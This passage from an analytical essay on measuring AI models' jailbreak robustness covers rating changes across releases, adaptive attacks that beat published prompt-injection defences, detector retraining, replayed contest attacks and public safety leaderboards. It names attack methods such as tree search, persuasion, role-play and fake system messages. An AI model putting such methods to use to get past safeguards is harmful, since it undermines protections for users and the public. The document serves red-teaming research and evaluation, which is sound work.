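| Break rate, one-shot persuasion | 3.0% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Break rate, both methods | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
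| Attempts that drew a reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |

The update made the model more robust to some attacks. Against tree search, the break rate for child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. On cybersecurity, Fable 5.1 had a break rate of 1.2% for the two methods combined, compared with 9.2% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1's break rates were highest for requests about psychological manipulation (45.6%) and white-collar crime (31.7%), where an attacker can easily claim a professional reason for asking.

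### The changes as rating steps

The overall break rates correspond to −2.79 logits for Claude Opus 4.8, −3.58 for Fable 5 and −2.42 for its update. If the attackers were equally skilled throughout, robustness rose by 0.78 logits with Fable 5 and fell by 1.16 with the update.

Refusals complicate the comparison because Fable 5 returned nothing in 44% of attempts, and an empty reply can't count as harmful. The table shows the changes in robustness, in points, for all attempts and for only those that got a non-empty reply.

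| Attempts compared | Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 | Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods, all attempts | +136 | −202 |
| Both methods, answered only | +49 | −149 |
| Tree search, all attempts | +98 | −103 |
| Tree search, answered only | +8 | −42 |
| Persuasion, all attempts | +346 | −517 |
| Persuasion, answered only | +264 | −472 |

Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 against tree search came almost entirely from answering less often. The differences in resistance to persuasion mostly remain.

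The figures for all attempts measure how often attackers succeed, because an attacker who gets no reply has failed. The figures for answered attempts alone are more useful for guessing what would happen if the developer relaxed its blocking, but only roughly, since Fable 5 may have refused the most blatant requests and answered milder ones than the other models did.

Anthropic relaxed some of its blocking in the update. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard’* reports 60% fewer false alarms from the cybersecurity safeguards. But that change can't explain much of the lost robustness, because cybersecurity requests produced only 17 of the 1,282 breaks.

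### Different attackers and different judges

With hundreds of breaks for each model, chance adds an error of only about 10 points to each step. A larger problem is that Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two. If the newer attacker was 0.5 logits more skilled, the update reduced robustness by 0.66 logits rather than 1.16.

Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised the break rates of both methods about equally and could not have improved the child-safety results. The first argument is weaker than it looks, because one-shot persuasion depends entirely on how well the attacker writes a single message. A better writer could therefore gain more there than in tree search, where feedback also helps a weaker attacker. Franco also describes the tree-search gap between Fable 5 and its update as zero among answered attempts, although the published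 rates are 9.7% and 12.1%. Still, the new attacker would have to be almost three logits more skilled to explain the whole change in persuasion, which seems unlikely for two models of similar size from the same family. Running the new attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but Franco has not done so.

The choice of judges also affects the ratings. With the three-judge panel in the first version of the study, Opus 4.8 had a break rate of 7.6% for the same two methods. With the new panel, the rate fell to 5.76%, which raised the model's rating by 51 points although the model had not changed. Franco applied the new panel to all three models, so this shift does not distort the comparison between them. But the results still depend on how many judges must agree. The update lowered the rating by 149 points if one vote is enough for a break and by 286 if all five judges must agree. Opus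 4.8 was less robust than Fable 5.1 when one or two votes were enough, and more robust when three or more were required.

The study counts a rude message and a working piece of malware as one break each. Anthropic defines a jailbreak more narrowly. In June, responding to a different claim about Fable 5, the company told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak must bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities such as developing bioweapons. Many of Franco's breaks would not meet that definition.

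### Anthropic's own tests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 supports the finding that the update lost some robustness. It reports how often the models avoided helping with plainly harmful requests, without the extra safeguards that protect the public service. Through the API, with no added instructions, this rate fell from 96.94% for Fable 5 to 94.67% for Fable 5.1, a drop of about 100 rating points. On claude.ai, where Anthropic adds its own safety instructions, the rate barely changed, from 99.54% to 99.53%.

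These tests did not adapt attacks to the models, so the rates are not comparable with Franco's. But Anthropic's reviewers also found the new model somewhat more susceptible to framings that make a harmful request look legitimate, which fits the persuasion results. In other tests, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5 against an automated attacker seeking help with cyberattacks, and its underlying model did better than any earlier Anthropic model on an external test of indirect prompt injection. The same release could therefore correctly rise on a leaderboard for agents and fall on one for chatbots.

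### How much uncertainty to add at a release

A release, like a known patch, calls for a one-off addition to the rating's variance. The typical size of the two steps in Franco's study is

√((0.78² + 1.16²) / 2) ≈ 0.99 logits, or 172 points

Adding a deviation of 172 points at a release allows for as much change as nearly two years of the weekly drift in the earlier Glicko example.

Two steps are so little evidence that, if steps follow a normal distribution centred on zero, their typical size could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 6 logits. One of the two is also not an ordinary update, since Fable 5 began a new product line and Opus 4.8 has its own successor, Opus 5. The right addition depends on the attack, and would be about 100 points for a leaderboard based on tree search and 440 for one based on persuasion. A full logit is a reasonable starting value, which organisers should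 revise as they observe more releases.

The two steps give no reason to expect a new release to be more robust than its predecessor, so its rating should start at the predecessor's level.

### The versioned rating

A versioned rating treats each release as a new competitor:

1. Keep the old version in the record with its own results, which still help to measure the attackers who faced it.
2. Start the new version at the old version's rating, and add the release variance to the old version's variance.
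3. Update the new version's rating using only attempts made on it.
4. After several releases, compare the actual steps with the assumed deviation and adjust it.

The table compares this method with two alternatives. One continuous rating pools the results of both versions, as a static fit would. A fresh start gives the new version the usual Glicko rating of 1500 and a rating deviation (RD) of 350. In the example, attackers rated 1500 have already made 10,000 attempts on the old version. Its break rate is Fable 5's 2.72%, so its rating is 2121. The new version has Fable 5.1's break rate of 8.19%, so its true rating is 1920. The figures assume an average number of breaks and show 95% intervals.

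| Attempts on the new version | One continuous rating | Versioned rating | Fresh start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2121 ± 21 | 2121 ± 338 | 1500 ± 686 |
| 50 | 2120 ± 21 | 1967 ± 170 | 1895 ± 161 |
| 200 | 2114 ± 20 | 1933 ± 88 | 1913 ± 86 |
| 1,000 | 2091 ± 18 | 1923 ± 39 | 1918 ± 39 |

The continuous rating is still 171 points too high after 1,000 attempts, and its interval never includes the true value. The versioned rating and the fresh start soon agree, because 200 attempts produce about 16 breaks, enough that the starting point no longer matters much. The example isn't evidence that 172 points is the right addition, since that figure comes partly from this same step.

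The versioned rating is most useful on release day, when buyers are choosing and nobody has attacked the new model. Its interval then corresponds to a break rate between 0.4% and 16%, which is wide but much more informative than the fresh start's 2% to 98%. This advantage would last longer for more robust models because their breaks are rarer.

The drawback of an inherited rating is that it is based on attacks against the previous version. A developer could release a weak update under a well-rated name and advertise the old rating. Organisers can discourage this by marking the rating as provisional until attackers have made a few hundred attempts on the new version. Starting a new rating is fairer when a release shares little with its predecessor except the name.

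### Updates under the same name

Version numbers miss many of the changes that matter. Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards several times in the 12 weeks before the update:

- At launch on 9 June, hidden safeguards made the model's answers worse for some requests about training advanced AI. After complaints, Anthropic replaced them within days with a visible switch to Opus 4.8, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.
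- On 1 July, the model returned from a suspension caused by US export controls, with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that it blocked one reported attack technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests.
- In August, Anthropic reduced the model's biology blocks by about 85%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

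Users can easily misread such changes. After Fable 5 returned in July, many thought the model itself had become weaker. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) describes outside tests suggesting that the model was the same and that a classifier was passing difficult tasks to Opus 4.8. The new classifier is probably also why Chatbot Arena recalculated Fable 5's scores using only votes from 1 July onwards.

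A version should therefore mean the whole system an attacker faces, including its instructions, classifiers and any substitute model. Fable 5.1 and the restricted Mythos 5.1 share an underlying model but have different safeguards, so they need separate ratings.

When a substitute model answers, it can also be unclear which model's robustness the result measures. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that two companies that test general ability handled substitute answers differently. Artificial Analysis included Opus 4.8's substitute answers in Fable 5's score, while Vals AI published one score with them and another that counted every refusal as a failure. A red-teaming contest could similarly count a break of the substitute against the whole service and record separately which model replied.

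When developers don't announce changes, organisers must spread the extra variance over time. If they expect one hidden change, typically of 172 points, every 13 weeks, they should add a deviation of 172/√13, or about 48 points, each week. That is nearly three times the 17 points in the earlier Glicko example, so every interval would be wider even if nothing had changed. Developers who want narrow intervals would then have a reason to publish their update dates.

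However, developers have a security reason for staying quiet about changes. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic explained that it had hidden safeguards because attackers can probe visible ones, which therefore take longer to make robust. The company still concluded that hiding them had been the wrong choice. If developers published only the date of a change, organisers would have most of what they need, with very little given away to attackers.

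### After a patch, attackers adapt

Blocking 99% of uses of a known technique shows that a patch works against that technique, but attackers can look for another. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against attackers who changed their methods to suit each one. Most of the defences had originally reported break rates near zero. The attackers included

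- a language model that reinforcement learning trained to write better attacks
- an evolutionary search, in which a language model kept modifying the most promising attacks
- a method that used the target model's internal calculations to choose words, for one defence
- more than 500 people in a contest with $20,000 in prizes

The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

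| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate detector to block attacks | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the defence |

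A fixed set of attacks had succeeded against Meta SecAlign 2% of the time. Adaptive attackers raised that to 96%, a jump of about 7 logits, but not all of it reflects greater skill, because they could make many tries at each task. Even without adapting, an attacker with a 2% chance per try would have a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in about 160 independent tries.

On a subset of tasks that both people and the automated search attacked, the contest participants together solved every task and the search solved 69%. This comparison favours the participants, since hundreds of them worked on the tasks and a task counted as solved if any one of them succeeded.

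The training records also show why a new defence can look strong at first. Against a defence called Data Sentinel, the reinforcement-learning attacker initially failed almost every time, then found a few partial successes and quickly refined them into a reliable attack. A rating based on the first days after a patch would not reflect this improvement. If a one-logit patch cuts the break rate from 2.9% to 1.1%, and attackers then regain 0.8 logits by finding a way around it, the rate climbs back to 2.4%. Organisers should therefore keep adding extra variance for several weeks after a patch, so that the rating can move back down.

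### Detectors that retrain themselves

Developers can also adapt, for example by retraining their detectors as attacks change. Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *JailbreaksOverTime*, using records from February to December 2023. When they trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

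They then retrained a detector every week on new prompts, using its own classifications as the labels. This reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%, while the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts. It worked as well as having people label all the new prompts. The method worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the detector to recognise most new ones. It would fail against a completely new technique, because the detector would label those attacks harmless and then be retrained on those wrong labels.

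The attacks were also easier to keep up with than those in a contest. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks were simulated uses of 76 prompts from a public website, with popular and trending prompts appearing more often. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to evade it. Detectors did much worse in later studies that dropped this assumption. Nasr and colleagues tested four detectors, and adaptive attacks beat three of them more than 90% of the time. Later attacks in LLMail-Inject were also harder for the text classifier to detect.

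Although weekly retraining technically creates a new version every week, it is better treated as gradual drift, with the addition of 172 points of deviation reserved for new models and major changes to their safeguards. Adding 172 points every week would make the rating too uncertain. With 200 attempts a week and a break rate near 2.8%, the RD would stay at about 69, twice the 34 in the earlier Glicko example.

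## Testing old attacks on new models and new attacks on old models

When attackers and models improve by the same amount, the break rate stays the same. Testing each side against earlier versions of the other can show whether both have improved. Computer scientists have done this with simulated animals, and biologists with living parasites and their hosts. Organisers of red-teaming contests have done part of it by rerunning recorded attacks on newer models.

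### Ancestral opponents in simulated evolution

In the mid-1990s, Cliff and Miller evolved simulated pursuers and evaders, each controlled by a neural network. A pursuer's score depended on the evaders of its own generation, so a rising score might just mean that the evaders had become worse. Cliff and Miller therefore saved the best individuals from every generation and tested them against earlier generations of opponents. If the pursuers are making lasting progress, each one should beat the evaders of earlier generations, and the oldest ones most easily.

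Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, applied this test to rock–paper–scissors, where every move has a counter. They evolved two populations of 20 players for 256 generations. Each player's genes set how often it chose each move, and players who scored well against the other population were more likely to reproduce. The populations kept countering each other, completing a cycle through the three moves about every 40 generations. The best players beat some generations of ancestors and lost to others in a regular pattern, which showed that the populations were returning to earlier strategies even though each was always adapting to its current opponents.

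The test is less useful when the cycles are irregular, because its results then look like the results of random change. Of 22 published plots that Cartlidge and Bullock found, eight showed progress, four showed none, and ten showed an irregular patchwork that could come from either cycling or random drift.

### Parasites from the past and future

Biologists call a similar design a time-shift experiment. Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues (2007), in *Host–parasite ‘Red Queen’ dynamics archived in pond sediment*, ran one with mud from a Belgian pond, where water fleas and their bacterial parasite both leave dormant forms in the sediment. They cut two cores of the mud into layers that each covered about two to four years, hatched the fleas' eggs and revived the parasites. They then exposed fleas from each layer to parasites from the layer below, the same layer and the layer above.

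On average, parasites from the fleas' own time infected 65% of them, compared with 55% for parasites from the past and 57% for those from the future. The parasites had adapted to the fleas around them, then lost that advantage as the fleas changed. Testing only pairs from the same period would not have revealed this, because their infection rate showed no overall trend across the layers.

The parasites did become steadily more harmful to the fleas they infected. A contest's break rate could similarly stay flat while the breaks become more serious.

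The time-shift effect was clear in the core where the researchers took three parasite samples per layer, but not in the core where they took only one. An organiser who saves a single attacker from each period might also mistake that attacker's peculiarities for a change over time.

Other species show lasting progress. When Buckling and Rainey grew bacteria together with a virus that infects them, viruses from later in the experiment infected the bacteria more often than viruses from the same time did, and viruses from earlier infected them less often. In *Host–parasite coevolution and patterns of adaptation across time and space*, Gandon, Buckling and colleagues (2008) call this pattern an arms race and the water fleas' pattern fluctuating selection.

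### The four pairings in a contest

Suppose a contest's attackers improve from skill 0 to skill 1 in a year, while a developer raises a model's robustness from 3.5 to 4.5. The table shows the break rate for each pairing.

| | Early model | Late model |
|---|---|---|
| Early attackers | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| Late attackers | 7.6% | 2.9% |

An ordinary scoreboard would report a 2.9% break rate in both years, but the other two pairings show that the attackers and the model both improved. Late attackers break the early model at a rate one logit higher than early attackers do, so attackers gained one logit of skill. Early attackers break the late model at a rate one logit lower than they break the early model, so the model gained one logit of robustness.

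This calculation assumes that the logit of a break is simply skill minus robustness. Under that assumption, any three of the pairings would be enough to work out both gains, and the remaining one provides a check. If L(a, m) is the logit of the break rate for attackers a on model m, then

L(late, late) − L(late, early) − L(early, late) + L(early, early) = 0

If the assumption holds, the attackers' gain should be the same on both models. With 2,000 independent attempts for each pairing, the 95% interval for the gain on the early model would be about ±0.3 logits. The interval for the difference in gain between the two models would be about ±0.6 logits, so this check would miss moderate departures from the assumption.

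In LLMail-Inject, Microsoft used recorded attacks to test old and new email detectors against both old and new attacks. Updating the text classifier improved detection on the logit scale by 0.32 for attacks from the first phase and 0.25 for attacks from the second. Because these gains were similar, subtracting the classifier's rating from the attacker's described the results for that classifier well. But the same attacker ratings would not also have fitted the results for TaskTracker, another detector.

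### When advantages are cyclical

Suppose the developer fixes a weakness to role-play attacks but accidentally makes the model more vulnerable to fake system messages. Attackers then switch to fake messages.

| | Early model | Late model |
|---|---|---|
| Early attackers | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| Late attackers | 1.1% | 2.9% |

The scoreboard would again show 2.9% in both years. But attackers have lost one logit of skill when measured on the early model and gained one when measured on the late model, so the check gives 2 instead of 0. Neither side has improved overall, and giving each attacker a single skill rating and each model a single robustness rating cannot reproduce all four rates.

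Something like this can happen with real models. In Franco's study, one-shot persuasion almost stopped working on Claude Fable 5, then worked better than ever on Fable 5.1. An attacker who gave up on persuasion after trying it on Fable 5 would have had good reason to try it again after the update.

Two dates may not be enough to distinguish a cycle from an arms race. Gandon and colleagues show that the two look alike over short periods, since parasites can gain on their hosts during part of a cycle. They also give a simple model of a cycle, in which the average infection rate for parasites sampled a time D after their hosts is

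½ + a cos(C − 2πD/T) × [sin(πG/T) / (πG/T)]²

Here a is the size of the fluctuations, T is the length of the cycle, C measures how far the parasites lag behind the hosts, and G is the time over which the researchers pool their samples. When D equals T, the infection rate is the same as for contemporary pairs, so nothing seems to have changed. When G equals T, the bracketed term is zero and the cycle disappears from the results. A contest organiser who pooled attacks over a full cycle could miss the cycle in the same way.

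It is therefore better to save attackers and models from several dates. *CRISPR-Cas immunity leads to a coevolutionary arms race* describes an experiment that paired bacteria from days 1, 4 and 9 of an infection with viruses from each of the same days, then analysed the results on the logit scale.

Even a large table covers only opponents that already exist. Simione and Nolfi (2019) distinguish progress against current, ancient and new opponents. They report that simulations in which opponents evolve together had not shown long-term progress against new opponents, and that the most common outcome was a cycle in which opponents abandoned and rediscovered strategies. A buyer of an AI model cares most about new attackers, so success against old ones is useful but incomplete evidence.

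### Replaying recorded attacks

After Gray Swan's 2025 challenge, the organisers selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, one attack per forbidden behaviour broke the models on 20% to 60% of behaviours, and ten attacks per behaviour brought most models close to 100%. The attacks also worked well on the two new models, so those models shared weaknesses that attackers had found in others.

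After the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, Dziemian and colleagues replayed their 2,679 successful attacks on Gemini 3 Pro as well as on the models from the contest, which allows a more direct comparison between generations. The attacks worked 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro and 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro. If we treat this gap as a change in robustness, it is about 1.5 logits, or 253 points on the chess scale.

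This comparison is somewhat unfair to Gemini 2.5 Pro, since some of the attacks were chosen because they had broken it. But the organisers took at most nine attacks for each model and behaviour, so no more than 369 were chosen for breaking Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all of those had worked on the older model and none on the newer one, removing them would leave a gap of about 0.9 logits. So Gemini 3 Pro was clearly more robust to these attacks.

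The replay doesn't show how much attackers have improved since the contest. That would require later attackers to try Gemini 2.5 Pro again.

A model's settings also affect how often attacks succeed. The attacks worked on Kimi K2 30% of the time when it reasoned before answering and 35% when it did not, a difference of 0.23 logits. Organisers comparing two generations should therefore use the same settings for both where possible, or at least report how the settings differ.

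A replay can also make a model look more robust when nothing has changed. Suppose 200 attacks each have a 50% chance of working, and organisers save the 100 that happen to succeed. When they rerun those attacks on the same model, about 50 will fail, so the success rate will fall from 100% to about 50% without any patch. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked at least 50% of the time when repeated on the model they had first broken, so such failures can be common.

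Organisers should rerun each attack several times on both the old and new models, and compare the two sets of reruns. They should also include a random sample of attacks that originally failed. Otherwise, the test can't detect an update that makes a previously useless attack work.

The mix of attacks also affects the result. Only 44 of the 2,679 attacks came from breaks of Claude Opus 4.5, and most came from breaks of less robust models. A future model could resist nearly all of them and still be vulnerable to the few people who know how to attack robust models.

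### Attackers and defenders trained together

Researchers who train attackers and defenders together could easily run the full test, because they can save both programs at every stage. *MAGIC* (2026) freezes the attacker while training the defender, then trains the attacker in turn. Each round of *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) runs two training jobs for the attacker, then one for the defender. For each job, the attacker writes 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful behaviours, or 1,536 attacks. Pairing every attacker with every defender from five rounds would take 25 batches of this size, or 38,400 attacks, all of which a computer could write and judge.

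Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained a single language model to play both attacker and defender. During training, the defender's results improved and the attacker succeeded less often. Those results alone can't show whether the defender became stronger or the attacker weaker.

Liu and colleagues therefore also tested the defender on fixed benchmarks and against outside attack methods. For a model with 14 billion parameters, training reduced the success rate of PAIR, a program that keeps rewriting its prompts, from 21.8% to 10.8%. The success rate of another program, AutoDAN, fell from 17.0% to 10.5%, and that of X-Teaming, which attacks over several messages, fell from 76% to 66%. Robustness rose by 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 logits respectively, so the gain depended on the attack. Liu and colleagues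 do not appear to have tested saved attackers against defenders from other stages of training.

*CHASE* (2026) comes closer to a time-shift experiment. It reports results for defenders from three successive rounds against the same five types of attack, which the researchers had kept out of training. The average harmfulness of the models' answers, scored from 0 to 1, fell from about 0.48 for the original model to 0.272, 0.162 and then 0.115 over the three rounds. Each round improved the defender by less than the one before.

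The attacker's raw success rate rose over the same rounds, but the quality of its successful attacks fell sharply because it had difficulty preserving the original harmful request while getting past the defence. Running all three saved attackers on the original model would show whether they had become more skilled or had just learned to exploit the success metric.

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) jointly trained an attacker and a defender as separate models, and they suggest using the attacker to test other systems. A saved attacker could serve as an anchor in public contests because, unlike a recorded attack, it can write a new prompt for each target. If it can react to the target's answers, organisers should reset it before each test so that it doesn't carry over what it has learned.

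### Keeping old models and attacks usable

Recorded attacks can't adapt, so a low success rate on a new model is much weaker evidence of robustness than a high one is of weakness. An old attack that still works shows that the weakness remains, but one that fails might work again after a small change in wording. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks beat defences that had stopped nearly all fixed ones. A good test would therefore start with recorded attacks and then let people or programs modify the ones that fail.

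Once a company withdraws a model that runs only on its own servers, outsiders can no longer test new attackers on it. Anyone can keep a copy of a model with downloadable weights, but in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena such models had higher break rates than the Claude and GPT models, so attackers' progress on them may not match their progress on more robust models.

Developers could instead keep private copies of withdrawn models for contests, or give them to a government institute. Each copy would need to preserve the whole system that attackers originally faced. If the organisers have since replaced the judge, the new judge should also reassess the old results.

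Attackers are harder to preserve than models. People who return a year later have learned in the meantime, so organisers need recorded attacks and saved programs to show how the attackers of a year ago would do against the new model. Beginners can't replace those earlier attackers either, because they can now read about attacks that nobody knew a year ago. Returning attackers are still useful for comparing the old and new models, especially if organisers assign the models at random and conceal which is which.

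An old model can become a poor anchor if attackers practise on it for too long. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, a single tactic accounted for 86% of its attacks, whereas no tactic exceeded 30% when the defender changed too. Attackers in a contest might similarly learn the quirks of a retained model without becoming better at attacking others.

Organisers can limit this by replacing the retained model from time to time and including both the old and new ones in one contest. Each replacement adds some error. If each comparison between the old and new models has a standard error of 0.15 logits and the errors are independent, the total standard error after four replacements is 0.3 logits.

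Recorded attacks can also become poor anchors because developers may train on them. Dziemian and colleagues give each participating company the attacks on its own models and on models with downloadable weights, and give the complete data to the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. This helps companies repair their models, but replaying those attacks later may then measure how well a model recognises familiar attacks. It is unclear whether Google had any of the attacks before it finished Gemini 3 Pro.

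Organisers can measure the effect of this training with a sealed set of attacks that they never share with developers. Suppose a new model reduces the success rate of shared attacks from 45% to 16%, but that of comparable sealed attacks only from 45% to 30%. The model appears to gain 1.5 logits on the shared attacks and 0.6 on the sealed ones. The sealed figure is the better estimate of general improvement, and the difference suggests that the developer trained on the shared attacks.

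Organisers should randomly assign each attacker to one of the two sets and put all of that person's attacks in it, so that the sets are comparable but separate. Dividing individual attacks at random would leave near-copies in both sets. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the successful attacks in each of the four most widely applicable groups of near-identical prompts all came from one person, a different person for each group. Training on one prompt from such a group could protect a model against the rest, including the sealed ones.

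Publishing only attacks that pose little risk to other models is no substitute for keeping a sealed set. The 95 attacks that Dziemian and colleagues released had broken Qwen but no closed model, so they would be little use for measuring improvements in the most robust systems.

Sealed attacks also become less reliable with use, because testing a model on a company's servers sends the prompts to that company, which could save them and use them in training. An organiser could divide a set of 2,679 attacks into four parts and use a new part each quarter, but would need new sealed attacks after a year. With about 670 attacks per part and a success rate near 16%, the 95% interval would be about ±0.2 logits, or 36 points, if the attacks were independent. That is enough to detect a difference as large as the one between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro.

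## How public safety scoreboards report a standing that keeps changing

Four public scoreboards compare how well AI models resist attack. FAR.AI estimates what it costs to break a model, Gray Swan and 0DIN report break rates, and MLCommons reports how much worse models behave under attack. Each result applies to one version of a model, tested on certain dates, but buyers may rely on it months later. Between late July and early September 2026, 0DIN's average break rate fell by more than half, and readers can't tell why from the published figures.

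### What the scoreboards measure

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation in California, launched its leaderboard in July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined 67 mostly public techniques, such as personas, encodings and false claims of authority, into ready-made attacks. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an expert chose. The attacks asked for help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, nuclear or explosive weapons. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one of five domains.

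MLCommons is a consortium that runs AI benchmarks. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 harmful requests to eight models with downloadable weights, first unchanged and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. They call this 7.57 percentage point difference the resilience gap.

0DIN's *LLM Security Rankings* uses jailbreaks that outside researchers submit. 0DIN checks them and runs the accepted ones, which it calls probes, on a range of models. For its Frontier Hazard Tracker, Gray Swan tests each new release with private sets of attacks. It also publishes results from its contests.

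| | FAR.AI | Gray Swan | 0DIN | MLCommons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Named release and reasoning setting | Named release with its own report | Model name | Named release |
| Date | Week of testing | Date on each report | Time since the last update | Edition of the benchmark |
| Attackers | 1,500 fixed combinations of techniques | Private attack sets, and people in contests | 1,697 probes from researchers | 11 known attacks, kept secret |
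| Effort | Dollars to find a universal jailbreak | Chance of a break in one attempt | Share of probes that work | Share of single prompts with unsafe answers |
| Interval | 95% interval for the number of jailbreaks, lower bounds for some costs | None on the front page | None on the rankings page | None yet |
| After a change | New tests at major releases | New report for each release it tests | New scans, though old results can remain | New editions |

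Gray Swan's separate reports come closest to the versioned ratings described earlier, though a model can still change under the same release name. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak when it tested Claude Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, but Anthropic relaxed the biology safeguards in August, so FAR.AI's biology result applies to the earlier safeguards.

Models with downloadable weights are easier to keep unchanged during testing. *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI's evaluation of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, points out that developers can't patch copies that people already have. MLCommons still depended on a hosting company to run the ten models it had selected, and it lost two of them when the company changed its catalogue.

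MLCommons also grades each model relative to a reference model, so a model's grade can change even if the model doesn't. A model with 18% unsafe answers is "Good" if the reference has 15%. If a later edition used a reference with 9%, the same model would be only "Fair". The resilience gap has a similar weakness, because it shrinks when a model gives more unsafe answers to plain requests. The reported gap fell from 19.8 points in the previous edition to 7.57 in the new one, but Maple and colleagues warn against reading this as progress, since the models, requests, attacks and judge all differed. The three smallest models in the new edition had an average gap of about 21 points.

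### What the intervals and error rates leave out

Of the 1,000 random combinations, 63 were universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5. The 95% interval is about 50 to 80 per 1,000. It accounts for chance in which combinations FAR.AI drew, but not for later changes to Grok or to attackers' methods.

Even if none of 1,000 randomly chosen combinations works, the true share that work could still be as high as 0.3%. There are more than 100 million possible combinations, so over 300,000 of them could work against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

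Readers can't use the error rate measured for MLCommons' AI judge to correct the benchmark's results. The judge wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe answers in a validation set, but those answers were probably harder to judge than average. If the same rate applied to the whole benchmark, the judge would flag at least 37.9% of answers even from a perfectly safe model, and the actual figure under attack was 18.65%. Maple and colleagues plan to publish margins of error in later editions and are withholding each model's results by type of harm until then.

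FAR.AI's judge rarely raised false alarms but missed 23.6% of real breaks in its validation set. If it missed the same share everywhere, a combination that really worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fail to count as universal. FAR.AI's reported jailbreak count is therefore probably too low.

### Why 0DIN's average fell from 18.0% to 7.2%

Two saved copies of 0DIN's page, from 26 July and 10 September 2026, show the change.

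| | July | September |
|---|---|---|
| Average break rate | 18.0% | 7.2% |
| Models | 22 | 26 |
| Scans | 43 | 40 |
| Unique probes | 1,697 | 1,697 |
| Average successful probes per model | 280.1 | 105.8 |
| Active researchers | 2,154 | 2,584 |

Some of the fall probably came from changes to the list of models. In July, about 6,160 probes succeeded against the 22 models, including 2,597 against Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.2. By September, all four had left the top five, where the lowest break rate was 14%.

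Llama 4 Scout's break rate had been 62%. Its weights are downloadable, so Meta could not have patched existing copies, though a hosting company could have added a filter. More likely, 0DIN removed the model or its old results. The scan counts support this, because the list grew by at least four models while total scans fell by three. If every listed model had been scanned, at least seven old scans must have dropped out of the count.

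But those four departures can't explain the whole fall. Even if 0DIN had replaced all four models with eight that resisted every probe, the average would have been about 137 successful probes per model, well above the 105.8 that 0DIN reported. Either other vulnerable models also left, or some of the models that stayed had better results.

GPT-5.6 may be one of the models that improved. If it was still on the list in September, its break rate had fallen from 36% to below 14%, a gain of at least 1.3 logits. GPT-5.4 had the same 492 successes in 1,385 probes on both dates, which suggests that 0DIN had kept the old result.

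| Possible cause | Data that would test it |
|---|---|
| Vulnerable models left the list | The full list on each date |
| More robust models joined | Results for the new models alone |
| Developers patched their models | Dated scans of the same models with the same probes |
| 0DIN replaced some probes | An identifier for each probe in each scan |
| Models faced different selections of probes | Results on the probes that all models faced |
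| The judge became stricter | Both judges' verdicts on the same saved answers |
| Old scans expired or the averaging changed | Scan dates and the formula for the average |

The total stayed at 1,697 probes, but 0DIN could have added new ones and removed the same number. Not every model faced all the probes. In September, the top five had each faced between 1,385 and 1,683.

0DIN could answer much of the question by publishing a second average of only the models and probes present on both dates. If that average had barely moved, changes to the list would explain most of the fall. If it had fallen sharply, 0DIN could then check the judge and look for patches.

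### How measures of effort age

Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that testers broke every frontier model they tried, although the attacks took much more work than before. Because whether a model can be broken no longer separates the best models, scoreboards can instead report how much effort a break requires.

FAR.AI expresses effort in dollars. In simplified form, the cost is the price of one attempt, multiplied by the number of attempts needed to test each combination and by the number of combinations an attacker tries before finding one that works. The result depends heavily on assumptions about how the attacker searches.

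| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | 63 | 18 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert choices | 385 | 231 |
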